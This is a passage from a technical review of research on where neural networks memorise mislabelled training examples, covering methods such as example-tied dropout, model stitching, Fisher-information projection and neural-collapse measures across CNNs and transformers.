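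### Giving each image its own channels

Maini and colleagues then tried to choose the location of memorisation in advance. Their method, example-tied dropout, divides the channels after every layer into two sets. One set is active for all images. During training, each image also uses a fixed random selection of channels from the other set. In a layer with 100 channels, 20 might always be active, and each image might also use its own 16 of the remaining 80. After training, the experimenter switches off all 80.

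Every image helps to train the shared channels, so features common to many images can develop there. Other images do not reinforce an arbitrary label in this way. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) explain in *Memorization Sinks* that, in shared units, training on other examples tends to overwrite what the network has memorised about one of them. Units reserved for particular examples are overwritten less, so memorised information accumulates there.

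The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-9 before and after switching off the image-specific channels. Accuracy on the mislabelled images is scored against their wrong labels.

| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Mislabelled, before | Mislabelled, after | Test, before | Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 90.8% | 99.3% | 3.1% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
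| SVHN | 99.9% | 95.8% | 99.6% | 1.4% | 89.5% | 89.6% |

A network that gave every mislabelled image its true class would match none of the wrong labels, so a match rate of 3.1% means that almost all of the memorisation has gone. Using fewer channels doesn't have this effect on its own, since networks of comparable sparsity, trained with ordinary dropout or with most of their weights removed, still fitted at least 99.5% of the wrong labels.

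Most of the clean CIFAR-10 images that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset, so the image-specific channels had held some useful memorisation as well as harmful memorisation. Reserving more shared channels kept more clean images correctly classified but also left more wrong labels memorised. Across 12 settings, accuracy on clean images ranged from 84.2% to 95.0% and accuracy on the wrong labels from 2.8% to 6.9%.

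This experiment shows that training can concentrate memorisation of the labels in channels chosen beforehand, but not that ordinary training does so. It also provides little evidence about the depth at which memorisation occurs, because there were image-specific channels after every layer.

Nanfack and Belilovsky placed a single dropout layer after the third block of ResNet-50 and trained the network on CelebA. Test accuracy on the worst group was about 45% with the image-specific channels active and about 80% with them switched off. They didn't compare different depths in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that the third block is a better place for memorisation than any other.

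The method depends on the wrong labels having no pattern. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues tested it on three kinds of corrupted data in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025). It worked for randomly chosen wrong labels, but failed when every corrupted image contained the same small visual trigger and carried the same wrong label. The network can learn that rule from many images at once, so the rule ends up in the shared channels. Swapping labels between two classes is an intermediate case, because the affected images have something in common but no identical trigger.

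Memorised text can be similarly hard to isolate. Ghosal and colleagues trained language models on 100 short stories repeated 128 times, along with 20,000 stories that appeared once. Trying to find and remove the units responsible for the repeated stories damaged the models' general ability more than removing memorised strings of random tokens did. Ordinary stories share grammar and vocabulary with the rest of the training data, so a model can memorise them using units it also needs for other text. Random tokens have less in common with other text, just as random wrong labels have little to do with their images, which may be why searching for individual units works comparatively well on both.

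## Joining clean and noisy networks, and filtering their weights

Here, a clean network is one trained on correct labels, and a noisy network is one that has fitted wrong labels. Replacing a run of consecutive layers in a noisy network with the matching layers of a clean one tests what happens when many layers lose what they learned from wrong labels at the same time. Resetting a single layer can't test this because it leaves the other layers intact.

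The swap doesn't work directly, because two networks rarely use their channels in the same way. Both may detect fur and wings, but in different channels and on different scales. Stitching solves this by adding a small layer at the join.

### How stitching works

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, build a hybrid of two networks, A and B, in five steps:

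1. Train A and B separately, then freeze all their weights.
2. Take the first ℓ layers of B and the layers of A that come after layer ℓ.
3. Put a joining layer between them. In a convolutional network this is a 1 × 1 convolution, which computes weighted sums of B's channels at each grid position, one for every channel that A's later layers expect. It can't combine neighbouring positions.
4. Train only the joining layer, using the task's training set.
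5. Measure the hybrid's error on test images and compare it with A's.

Suppose B has one channel for fur and one for wings, in that order, and A's later layers expect wings first and then fur at double strength. Without a joining layer, A would treat a patch of fur as a wing. The joining layer can correct this:

first output = 0 × fur + 1 × wings

second output = 2 × fur + 0 × wings

But if B's layers have discarded all information about wings, no weighted sum can restore it, and the hybrid will make mistakes that A doesn't. The hybrid's accuracy therefore measures functional similarity, meaning how well B's layers can do the job of the ones they replaced. Bansal and colleagues express this as the stitching penalty:

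penalty = min over s of error(A after ℓ ∘ s ∘ B up to ℓ) − error(A)

Here s is the joining layer, and ∘ means that the part on the right runs first. A penalty of zero or less means that B's layers are at least as good as A's own. The penalty can be negative, as when the researchers put early layers trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images into a network trained on 10,000 and the hybrid beat the original network.

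The joining layer has to be simple, or it could make up for what B's layers lack. To check that it was simple enough, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as B, which gave a high penalty, especially at later layers. When they trained all of A's remaining layers along with the join, the test could fail to distinguish a trained B from an untrained one.

Stitching also suits early layers better than linear probing does. A linear probe scores poorly on an early layer because the layer's features need more processing before a weighted sum can separate the classes. In a hybrid, A's later layers do that processing.

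### Early layers from a noisy network

Collins and colleagues inferred that clean and noisy networks extract the same features in their early layers. Bansal and colleagues tested this directly by joining the early layers of noisy networks to the later layers of a clean one. They used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 10%, 50% and 100% random labels in the noisy networks. At 10% and 50%, the first half of the noisy network's layers worked as well as the clean network's own. At 100% they did not, which fits Collins and colleagues' finding that networks trained on fully random labels behave differently.

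The test doesn't rule out memorisation in the early layers. The joining layer is trained to work with a clean network, so if the noisy layers faintly mark mislabelled images, it can give those marks zero weight and hide the evidence of memorised labels. Bansal and colleagues count the joining layer's ability to ignore information as an advantage of the method. Adding 1,000 channels of random numbers to a layer would make it look different on standard similarity measures, but a joining layer could drop them.

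A low penalty is also easier to achieve in early layers, since even an untrained network does less damage there. In late layers, a low penalty can mislead for a different reason. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together networks trained on different tasks and different kinds of data, and even used clusters of random noise in place of a network's representations. This works because, once each class has its own cluster, the joining layer only has to move each cluster to a place where the later layers return the right class. The clusters needn't contain anything else the original network learned about the images.

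*Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment* (2025) requires a joining layer to pass on what the later layers need without compensating for real differences between the networks. Training the joining layer for accuracy, as Bansal and colleagues did, risks such compensation. It can instead be trained to reproduce A's own activations as closely as possible, but it may then fail to pass on what the later layers need, because this training doesn't account for which activations matter to them.

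### Similar early layers, different late ones

Networks can also be compared without building a hybrid. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained one group of five networks on CIFAR-10's true labels and another group of five on a single fixed set of random labels. They then compared the same layer in different networks using canonical correlation analysis. This looks for a weighted sum of one network's channels and a weighted sum of the other's that rise and fall together across images as closely as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If ρᵢ is the correlation of pair i, the distance between the layers is

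d = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ

The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for pairs that account for more of the layer's activity. If two pairs have correlations of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1.

In the early layers, networks were equally similar whether they had trained on true or random labels. In later layers, networks trained on true labels resembled one another much more than networks trained on random labels did. Two networks that had memorised the same random labels were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on true labels. So there are many ways to fit one set of random labels, and they differ mainly in the later layers. There was already evidence of this in the outputs of Attri and Guth's 20 networks, which agreed on the training images but disagreed on new ones.

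Morcos and colleagues found that early layers were similar even with fully random labels, but Bansal and colleagues found that the first half of such a network worked poorly in place of clean layers. Both findings can be true if fully random labels change the first few layers little but alter those closer to the middle. Morcos and colleagues also averaged each channel over all positions in its grid, which hides differences in where a feature appears.

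### Clean early layers under noisy late ones

In *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026) used stitching to study where memorisation happens. They compared clean networks with networks trained on partly wrong labels, using a custom convolutional network, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at several noise levels.

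"Cleaning" the early layers of a noisy network drastically reduced memorisation, improved accuracy on new images, and made the deeper layers function more like those of the clean network. Once the cleaning reached a certain depth, the network generalised about as well as one trained without any wrong labels. A network with noisy early layers and clean deep ones could not memorise the wrong labels perfectly. These results held across the networks and datasets.

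Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers matter as much as deep ones for generalisation, but that deep layers have the dominant role in memorisation. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is less secure because both arrangements reduced memorisation, as one would expect if the early layers mark an image and the deep layers turn the mark into a class. The two results also rest on different standards. A hybrid that still returned 95% of the wrong labels would have failed to memorise perfectly, even though it had memorised nearly all of them.

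Cleaning the early layers can correct a wrong label even if a deep layer stored it, so the correction doesn't show that the early layers stored the label. Suppose the early layers of a noisy network turn each image into a single number, with dogs between 3 and 4, and place one mislabelled dog at 3.42. A deep layer has learned to return "airplane" for any value between 3.41 and 3.43. The deep layer stores the exception, and the early layers contain nothing special about this dog. If clean early layers replace these and place the dog at 3.60, still within the range for dogs, the deep layer returns "dog" because its input is now outside the range that the exception covers.

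The same result would follow if the early layers had stored the exception. They could have moved the mislabelled dog to 8, among the airplanes, and left the deep layer with only a general rule. Clean early layers would put the dog back between 3 and 4. The early layers control whether the wrong label appears in both cases, but they store it only in this second case. Putting the noisy early layers under clean deep ones would distinguish the two, because the hybrid would return "dog" in the first case and "airplane" in the second. Gupta and colleagues found imperfect memorisation in this arrangement, so the early layers don't do all of the memorising, though they may do much of it.

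How the joining layer is trained matters here too. At the end of ResNet-18, where both sides have 512 channels, a 1 × 1 convolution has 262,144 weights, more than five for every CIFAR-10 training image. If it is trained on the noisy labels, it may memorise some of them itself. If it is trained on correct labels, it will tend to suppress whatever produces the wrong ones, so memorisation could fall even without any clean layers. Joining a noisy network's early layers to its own deep layers, with a joining layer trained in the same way, measures this effect.

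The meaning of a fall in memorisation also depends on whether the deep layers keep their weights when clean early layers replace the old ones. If they do, the fall shows that the stored wrong labels depended on the old early layers. If the deep layers are retrained on the noisy labels, it shows that clean early layers make wrong labels harder to fit, which is evidence about where a network could memorise rather than where it did.

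When Maini and colleagues retrained single layers on clean images, the network again predicted most of the wrong labels. This is compatible with the effect of cleaning many early layers, because a single retrained layer adapts to neighbours still shaped by mislabelled images, whereas cleaning all the early layers removes that influence. In the fine-tuned language models, too, replacing early layers prevented memorisation on more tasks than replacing late ones.

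### Keeping only the directions that matter most

Stitching replaces all the weights in a run of layers. A finer method removes only part of each weight matrix. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues chose which part to keep by measuring how sensitive the network's predictions are to changes in the weights.

Treat all of a layer's weights as one long vector, w, and change it by a small amount δ. Some changes hardly affect the network's predictions, and others affect them a lot. The average effect, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new class probabilities, is approximately

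½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, let p(c|xᵢ) be the probability that the network gives to class c for image xᵢ, and let s_ic be the gradient of log p(c|xᵢ) with respect to the weights. Then, for N images,

F = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c p(c|xᵢ) s_ic s_icᵀ

The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue gives the sensitivity of the predictions to changes along that direction. The projection keeps the part of w that lies along the k most sensitive directions, u₁ to u_k, and sets the rest to zero:

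w → (u₁ · w)u₁ + … + (u_k · w)u_k

F is an average over images, so it should be larger along directions that many images share. Suppose a layer has two weights and there are 1,000 images. Every image contributes 1 to the sensitivity of the first weight. Only one image, a mislabelled dog, depends on the second weight, and it contributes 20. The averages are then 1 and 0.02. If w = (3, 2), keeping only the direction with the higher average gives (3, 0). This doesn't affect the other 999 images, but it removes the weight that the dog's wrong label depended on.

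To test this, the researchers added 500 synthetic images to the CIFAR-10 training set. Each was Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of a randomly chosen class, labelled as another class chosen independently. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, until it classified every training image as labelled, including the noise. They then projected one layer at a time.

In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions was enough for near-maximum accuracy on both the training and test photographs, but the network gave the assigned label to fewer than 30% of the noise images. Guessing would score 10%, so the projection removed most of the memorisation but not all of it. The first convolution of the standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights, so 45 directions are about a tenth of them. In the last layer, keeping more directions raised accuracy on the photographs and the noise images together,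 and about 5% of the directions were enough for near-maximum accuracy on both.

Bernstein and colleagues explain the last-layer result by saying that the two kinds of image have merged by then. If earlier layers have already placed a noise image labelled "ship" among the ships, any last-layer weights that classify the ships correctly will also classify it as a ship. This suggests that the network mostly memorises the noise images before the last layer, much as Feldman and Zhang found for unusual images in a frozen ResNet-50.

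The first-layer result shows that classifying the noise images depends on parts of the first-layer filters that photographs hardly need. It doesn't show that the first layer stores the link between each noise image and its label. Later layers could store that link and fail only because the projected filters no longer supply the details they rely on. The same ambiguity arises when a stitched network has clean early layers.

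### Noise images and mislabelled photographs

Memorising an image of noise also differs from memorising a wrong label on a real photograph. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, it contains much more fine detail than a photograph. Filter components that respond to fine detail would then matter a lot for noise images and little for photographs, so removing them would separate the two by appearance alone. Mislabelled photographs can't be separated from correctly labelled ones this way, because a mislabelled dog looks like any other dog.

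The researchers' own measurements show this difference. They calculated how much each group of images contributed to each direction in the first layer. Photographs contributed most to the most sensitive directions, and noise images contributed most to the least sensitive ones. In a second ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels changed to a wrong class, mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same ratio across all directions.

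They also computed F for one image at a time and removed its most sensitive directions from the network. Removing nine directions for a noise image lowered accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while test accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. When they did the same for a mislabelled photograph, the network still gave 99.8% of the mislabelled group their wrong labels. The targeted photographs themselves reverted to their true class more often than they kept their wrong label. The network seems to handle the noise images partly as a group, using weights that many of them share, but to fit each mislabelled photograph more independently.

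Projection worked less completely on the network trained with wrong labels. In the first layer, the top directions still favoured correctly labelled images, and the network recovered the true class of mislabelled images well above chance, though it still gave some of them their wrong labels. Including mislabelled images in the calculation of F weakened the separation in a late convolutional layer, and removed it when the researchers projected all the layers together. Using this method to clean a whole network would therefore require knowing in advance which labels were right.

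That dependence on the data makes it hard to say at what depth the network memorises the wrong labels. How separable the late layer looks depends on which images enter the average, even though its weights stay the same. Because the calculation treats each layer separately, it also leaves out any memorisation that depends on weights in several layers acting together, the kind that a chain of marking and amplifying would produce.

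The separation doesn't need depth at all. Bernstein and colleagues proved that it can occur in a linear model in which each example has r useful features and d "barcode" features, random numbers that identify the example but say nothing about its class. The model trains on n examples, some with flipped labels, and can use the barcodes to fit the flips. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected squared error on new examples by

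V × d / (n − r − d − 1)

where V is the total variance of the label noise and n − r must be larger than d + 1. With 1,000 examples and ten useful features, the reduction is 0.11V for 100 barcode features and 4.2V for 800. More barcode features give the model more room to memorise, so deleting them helps more.

In practice nobody knows which features are barcodes, and ranking directions by sensitivity can confuse barcodes with weak but useful features. In the linear model, keeping every direction works best when few labels are wrong, because filtering would remove more useful information than noise. When more labels are wrong, keeping an intermediate number of directions gives the lowest error.

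## Where classes separate, with and without wrong labels

Most of the convolutional networks described so far group images by their wrong labels only near the output. This may be specific to memorisation, or late layers may do most of the sorting by class whether or not the labels are correct. Comparing these networks with ones trained on correct labels can help distinguish the two explanations.

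### Neural collapse and how to measure it

By the end of training, the last hidden layer of a classifier places all the training images with the same label at almost the same point. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this neural collapse in 2020. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, list four tendencies that make it up:

- The images of each class contract to the class mean.
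- The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean and spread out evenly. With N classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(N − 1), which is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
- The final layer's weights for each class come to point in the direction of that class's mean.
- The network in effect returns the class whose mean is nearest.

Collapse occurs even when every label is random, with images that share a label contracting to one point. Collapse in the last hidden layer therefore doesn't indicate whether a network has memorised. How the contraction builds up over the earlier layers is more informative.

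Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Are all layers created equal: A neural collapse perspective*, measured this contraction at many depths. (Their work is separate from the 2019 study of resetting layers with a similar title.) For two classes k and k′, the within-class variability is

V = (σ_k² + σ_k′²) / (2‖μ_k − μ_k′‖²)

where μ is a class's mean representation and σ² is the average squared distance of its images from that mean. Zhou and colleagues add up V over all pairs of classes.

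Suppose a layer has one unit, which outputs 1 and 3 for two dog images and 5 and 7 for two airplane images. The class means are 2 and 6, each σ² is 1, and V = 2/(2 × 16) = 0.0625. If the next layer outputs 1.5 and 2.5 for the dogs and 5.5 and 6.5 for the airplanes, each σ² falls to 0.25 and V falls to about 0.016. Doubling the distance between the means while keeping each σ² at 1 would have reduced V by the same amount.

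### Equal steps

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found that each layer of a trained network can reduce the variability by the same factor. They used a closely related measure,

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

where SS_w is the spread of images around their class means, SS_b is the spread of the class means around the overall mean, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. In the example above, D falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. Their law states that after l layers

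D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀

so the logarithm of D falls in a straight line. In a 20-layer perceptron trained on Fashion-MNIST, ρ was 0.818, which halves D about every three and a half layers. Across nine combinations of depth and optimiser, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.

The law emerges only late in training. At the start, D may rise with depth. The early layers then learn to reduce D faster than the late layers, which catch up afterwards.

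The fit is less impressive than the correlations suggest. He and Su mostly used narrow perceptrons and 1,000 images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They trained each network at several learning rates and kept the run that followed the law best. Their results show that networks can separate classes at a constant rate, but not that they usually do. The law also failed without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations over a batch of images. In residual networks it held only when each block counted as one step, and it was less clear in ResNet-18 than in shallower ones. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) gives a theory of contraction at a constant rate for deep linear networks, which have no ReLU.

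Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, explain why many networks depart from the law. They model a network as a chain of blocks joined by springs and pulled from one end. Each spring represents a layer, and its extension is the amount by which that layer reduces the logarithm of the variability. Friction represents the effect of the ReLU on the training signal. If the pull is steady, each spring stretches by μ/k more than the one before it, where μ is the friction and k the stiffness, so the last layers reduce the variability most. Shaking the chain frees the earlier blocks and evens out the extensions, and hard enough shaking makes the first springs stretch the most.

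Dropout, small batches and high learning rates add noise to training, which can shift class separation towards earlier layers. In one experiment on MNIST, a convolutional network separated the classes mostly in its late layers. Adding 5% dropout spread the separation more evenly across layers and improved test accuracy. Raising dropout to 30% shifted the separation to the early layers, and accuracy fell.

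Separation also shifted towards the early layers when Shi and colleagues randomly reset labels and added random noise to the images at the same time. This seems to conflict with the evidence that wrong labels take effect late, but the test can't isolate the effect of the labels.

### A sudden jump, and a plateau

On ImageNet, the classes seem to separate suddenly. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, ran 90,000 images from 300 classes through a trained 152-layer residual network. At each layer they measured the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class. This share was still 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 by the end of the network. In the middle of the network, half of an image's neighbours changed over 20 to 30 layers, but right after layer 142, 45% changed in a single layer. VGG and other architectures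 showed a similar late rise.

By layer 97 the images already formed two large groups, roughly animals and artefacts. During the jump these split into smaller groups, such as insects, birds and ships, and then into single classes.

The dataset explains part of the contrast with He and Su's equal steps, since the share of neighbours from the same class rose more smoothly when Doimo and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The measure probably matters too. With 300 classes of equal size, an image's own class supplies only 299 of its 89,999 possible neighbours, so random mixing would give a share of about 0.3%. A share of 10% already reflects a good deal of sorting. While the classes overlap, an image's neighbours can easily include more images from other classes than from its own. Those neighbours could therefore change suddenly once the overlap ends, even if the classes contract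 steadily.

Zhou and colleagues found a third pattern in deep residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The variability fell in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and fell again in the last layers. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 all had this plateau, but ResNet-18 did not. The extra layers in the deeper networks mostly lengthened the plateau and added little accuracy:

| Network | Plateau | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
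|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 94.72% | 74.52% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 95.55% | 75.91% |
| ResNet-101 | Yes | 95.58% | 75.93% |
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 95.58% | 76.01% |

Late layers can thus do much of the contracting without any wrong labels, though the classes may already be readable in earlier layers. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, fitted linear probes throughout a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. By layer 7 the probes had reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, mainly compressed each class and moved the classes apart. Training had changed these layers much less than the early ones, but resetting them to their starting weights still did serious damage.

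### The memorisation ratio

To study wrong labels, Zhou and colleagues trained ResNets and Swin transformers (vision transformers that compare patches within small windows) on CIFAR-10. They randomly shuffled different shares of the labels and then kept them fixed. Training lasted 200 epochs, with random crops and flips.

At each layer they calculated the variability twice, once on clean data and once on the noisy training data. The memorisation ratio is

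variability on clean data / variability on noisy data

The ratio is low in layers that group images by true class and high in layers that group them by given label. Zhou and colleagues call any layer with a ratio above 1 a memorisation layer.

Take a layer with one unit, and let two classes be centred on 0 and 10. A fifth of the images in each class carry the other class's label. Suppose that images placed together always have a variance of 1 around their centre, and that the clean data are the same images with their true labels. The ratio then depends on where the layer puts the mislabelled images:

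| Position of the mislabelled images | V by true label | V by given label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With their true class | 0.010 | 0.472 | 0.02 |
| Halfway between the classes | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 |
| With their given class | 0.472 | 0.010 | 47 |

In the first row, for instance, four-fifths of the images labelled "dog" lie around 0 and one-fifth around 10. The whole group has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 17. The "airplane" group has a mean of 8 and the same variance, so V = 34/(2 × 36) = 0.472.

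In the experiments, the ratio rose with depth in ResNets of every size and exceeded 1 only in the final layers. Deeper ResNets had higher ratios at the same noise level. In Swin transformers, the ratio stayed below 1 at every layer and was lower in deeper models. Accordingly, extra depth improved performance on clean data in Swin transformers but worsened it in ResNets.

The ResNet result agrees with the manifold capacity measurements in VGG-16, where given labels also became dominant in the last few layers. However, Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether the clean data are the training images with their true labels, as in the example, or the test images. Even a network trained on correct labels usually clusters its training images more tightly than new ones, so if the clean data are test images, some of the late rise would be ordinary overfitting.

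### How far to trust the contrast with Swin

Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast to architecture. They suggest that deep convolutional networks are more prone to overfit noisy labels because of their built-in assumptions, whereas transformers rely more on correlations in the data.

The training methods also differed. The ResNets used stochastic gradient descent with a starting learning rate of 0.1, and the Swin transformers used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate that rose to 0.001 and then declined. To attribute the result to architecture, one would have to train both kinds of network the same way, or at least show that the choice of optimiser doesn't matter.

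It is also unclear how many of the wrong labels each network had fitted by the end of training. If the Swin transformers fitted fewer, their low ratios would mean that they memorised less, and would be little evidence of where memorisation happens. If they fitted nearly all of them, the low ratios would mean that the last hidden layer still groups images mainly by true class, and that the final layer reads the wrong labels from small differences in other directions. The ratio adds up variability over all directions, so it could miss such differences.

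Transformers also weren't more robust to every kind of noise. When Zhou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the pictures and left the labels alone, the memorisation ratio instead rose faster with depth in the Swin transformers, and the noise harmed the deeper ones more.

The results on wrong labels also held on CIFAR-10N, in which people mislabelled 9.03%, 17.23% or 40.21% of the images. (The paper describes the middle set as random guesses, but guessing among ten classes would make 90% of the labels wrong.) Human errors are a different test because people are more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a truck. A network can learn some of these patterns from other examples, so fitting such an error is not entirely memorisation.

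### Comparing one noise level with another

Zhou and colleagues warn against using the ratio to compare networks trained at different noise levels, because the noisy data in the denominator change. In the two-class example, suppose two-fifths of the images are mislabelled instead of one-fifth, and the layer still places every image with its true class. V by given label rises from 0.472 to 6.25, and the ratio falls from 0.02 to 0.0016, although the layer has not changed. For a layer that places every image with its given class, the ratio rises from 47 to 625.

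Variability curves are more reliable if they use the same images and true labels at every noise level. Curves based on the given labels have the same problem as the ratio's denominator. Zhou and colleagues report that their curves shift upward as noise increases and treat this as a sign that the layers detect the noise. But some of the shift could come from the mix of true classes under each label, as with the single-class batches of Collins and colleagues.

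Probes fitted with true labels and scored on clean test images avoid the problem, since the test stays the same. In the ResNets and Swin transformers, probe accuracy differed little between noise levels in the early layers and more in the later ones. At higher noise levels, accuracy began to decline at an earlier layer. This is evidence that higher noise levels affect more layers, as Ortego and colleagues found in their four-block network.

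Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared noise levels without using labels at all. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each image's nearest neighbour in representation A and finds its rank among that image's neighbours in representation B. For N images,

Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × average rank

With 2,000 images, an average rank of 100 gives a value of 0.1. A value near 0 means that A's neighbours remain neighbours in B, and a value near 1 means that A's neighbours do not predict B's.

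Umar and colleagues found that in wide networks, moderate label noise left the hidden representations almost equivalent to those of networks trained on correct labels. The class scores, which the final layer computes from these representations, changed much more, so they conclude that noise mainly degrades the last layer. However, they used a perceptron with one hidden layer and a convolutional network with four convolutions, and compared the representations of test images only. Their result supports the finding that memorising networks retain true-class information, but it doesn't show where the memorised training images change groups.

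### Effective depth

Another way to compare noise levels is to ask how many layers a network needs before its training labels separate. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, call this the effective depth. At each layer they compute the mean representation of every labelled class and assign each training image to the nearest mean. Then

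effective depth = min{ l : error on the training labels at layer l ≤ ε }

Prediction depth gives a number for each image, whereas effective depth gives one for the whole training set.

Galanti and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks of different depths on correctly labelled data. Classes separated at about the same layer in every network that was deep enough, so adding more layers hardly changed the effective depth.

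Random labels increased the effective depth. In a ten-layer network with 400 channels per layer, trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2%, the effective depth rose from 5 with correct labels to 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random. In a ten-layer network with 50 channels, trained on MNIST with ε = 1%, it rose from 5 to 10 when 2% of the labels were random.

The CIFAR-10 result implies that the given labels took over well before the last layer. With 25% of the labels redrawn from all ten classes, a layer that sorted every image by true class would fail on 22.5% of the training labels. To get the error down to 2%, the layer has to place at least 91% of the wrongly labelled images nearest to the mean of their given class. The network did so about three layers before its end. (The exact layer is uncertain, because the paper's numbering seems to start at zero.)

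The narrow MNIST network needed all its layers even though it had far fewer wrong labels to fit. Its width is a plausible reason, since having only 50 channels gives each layer less capacity to separate exceptions, but the two experiments also used different datasets and thresholds.

Galanti and colleagues also noticed that classifying by the nearest class mean at an intermediate layer was often less affected by wrong labels than the network's output. This is probably because a class mean averages over many images, which also helps VeLPIC, the linear probe of Ketha and Ramaswamy.

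### How memorising loosens the classes

Collapse on the training images can go together with looser classes on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues studied this in the last hidden layer. They define the amount of memorisation as the total distance between the relabelled training images and the centres of their true classes, with the centres calculated from test images:

mem = Σ ‖h − h*‖

Here h is the representation of a relabelled image and h* is the centre of its true class. Dilation is the within-class variability of the test images. When the network moves a relabelled dog image far from the other dog images, mem increases, and if the test images of dogs also spread out, dilation increases too.

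They trained perceptrons with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, redrawing between 2.5% and 40% of the labels. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the square root of dilation rose roughly linearly with mem, as long as mem was not large.

The proposed mechanism is that a network can't easily move one image without moving similar ones. Suppose two images of dogs differ by 0.1 along some direction, and one of them is labelled "airplane". To place them 10 apart, the network could stretch that direction a hundredfold. New dog images that differ slightly along the same direction would then also end up far apart. This stretching may also explain why true-label capacity for test images drops in VGG-16's last layers.

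Label smoothing reduces this effect. It lowers the training target for the given label from 100% to, for example, 95%, and assigns the remaining 5% to the other class. Networks trained this way showed the same relationship between dilation and memorisation, but had less of both at each noise level. Their test accuracy was nearly always higher. The experiments covered only one layer, so they explain how memorisation can harm the grouping of new images but don't show at what depth the harm begins.

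### Is the 2018 clustering phase a late collapse?

Collins and colleagues assigned the last convolution of their 11-layer network to a clustering phase, because images of one class came together there at every noise level. Neural collapse would produce this result. If 50 images had contracted to one point at conv4_3, they would all have the same activations at each of the 16 grid positions. The 800 rows of the activation matrix would then be 50 copies of the same 16 rows, so at most 16 non-negative patterns would be needed to reproduce it, assuming no activations are negative.

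But a low non-negative rank doesn't prove contraction. Neural collapse also requires the classes to spread out evenly, which compressing single-class batches can't test. The clustering phase is therefore consistent with neural collapse but doesn't establish it.

If the two are related, the clustering phase is probably the end of a gradual process rather than a separate event. Zhou and colleagues found that the variability falls at a nearly constant rate in VGG networks trained on correct labels, and the 11-layer network has a similarly plain design. With correct labels, contraction can begin early because images with the same label already have much in common. With wrong labels, contraction by given label can't begin until later layers have moved the mislabelled images. This fits the suspicion that the four "memorisation" layers had not yet switched to the given labels. The noisier networks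 would then catch up at conv4_3. Measuring V at each layer of that network, by true label and by given label, would test this.

Network depth changes where such a boundary falls. Masarczyk and colleagues recorded the layer at which a linear probe first exceeded 95% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Skip connections | Layer | Share of the network's depth |
|---|---|---|---|
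| VGG-16 | No | 7 | 44% |
| VGG-19 | No | 7 | 37% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 13 | 72% |
| ResNet-34 | Yes | 20 | 59% |

In the VGG networks, classes became readable at the same layer after more layers were added, and the extra layers lengthened the part after it. Perceptrons behaved the same way. If the same holds for an 11-layer network extended to 20 layers, its classes would still become readable at about the same distance from the input, so a boundary expressed as a fraction of depth would move. None of these studies tested whether the layer at which wrong labels take over also stays at the same distance from the input. Where classes become readable also depends on the task, since ResNet-34 reached the same threshold at layer 29 on CIFAR-100.

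In the ResNets, the classes became readable later in the network, possibly because skip connections make the representation change less at each block. The table doesn't isolate this effect from other differences between the two designs. The plateau is even harder to attribute because it appeared only in very deep residual networks, and Zhou and colleagues note that plain networks are difficult to study at such depths. Training ResNet-18 with and without its skip connections on the same noisy labels would test more directly how they affect the layer at which the given labels take over.
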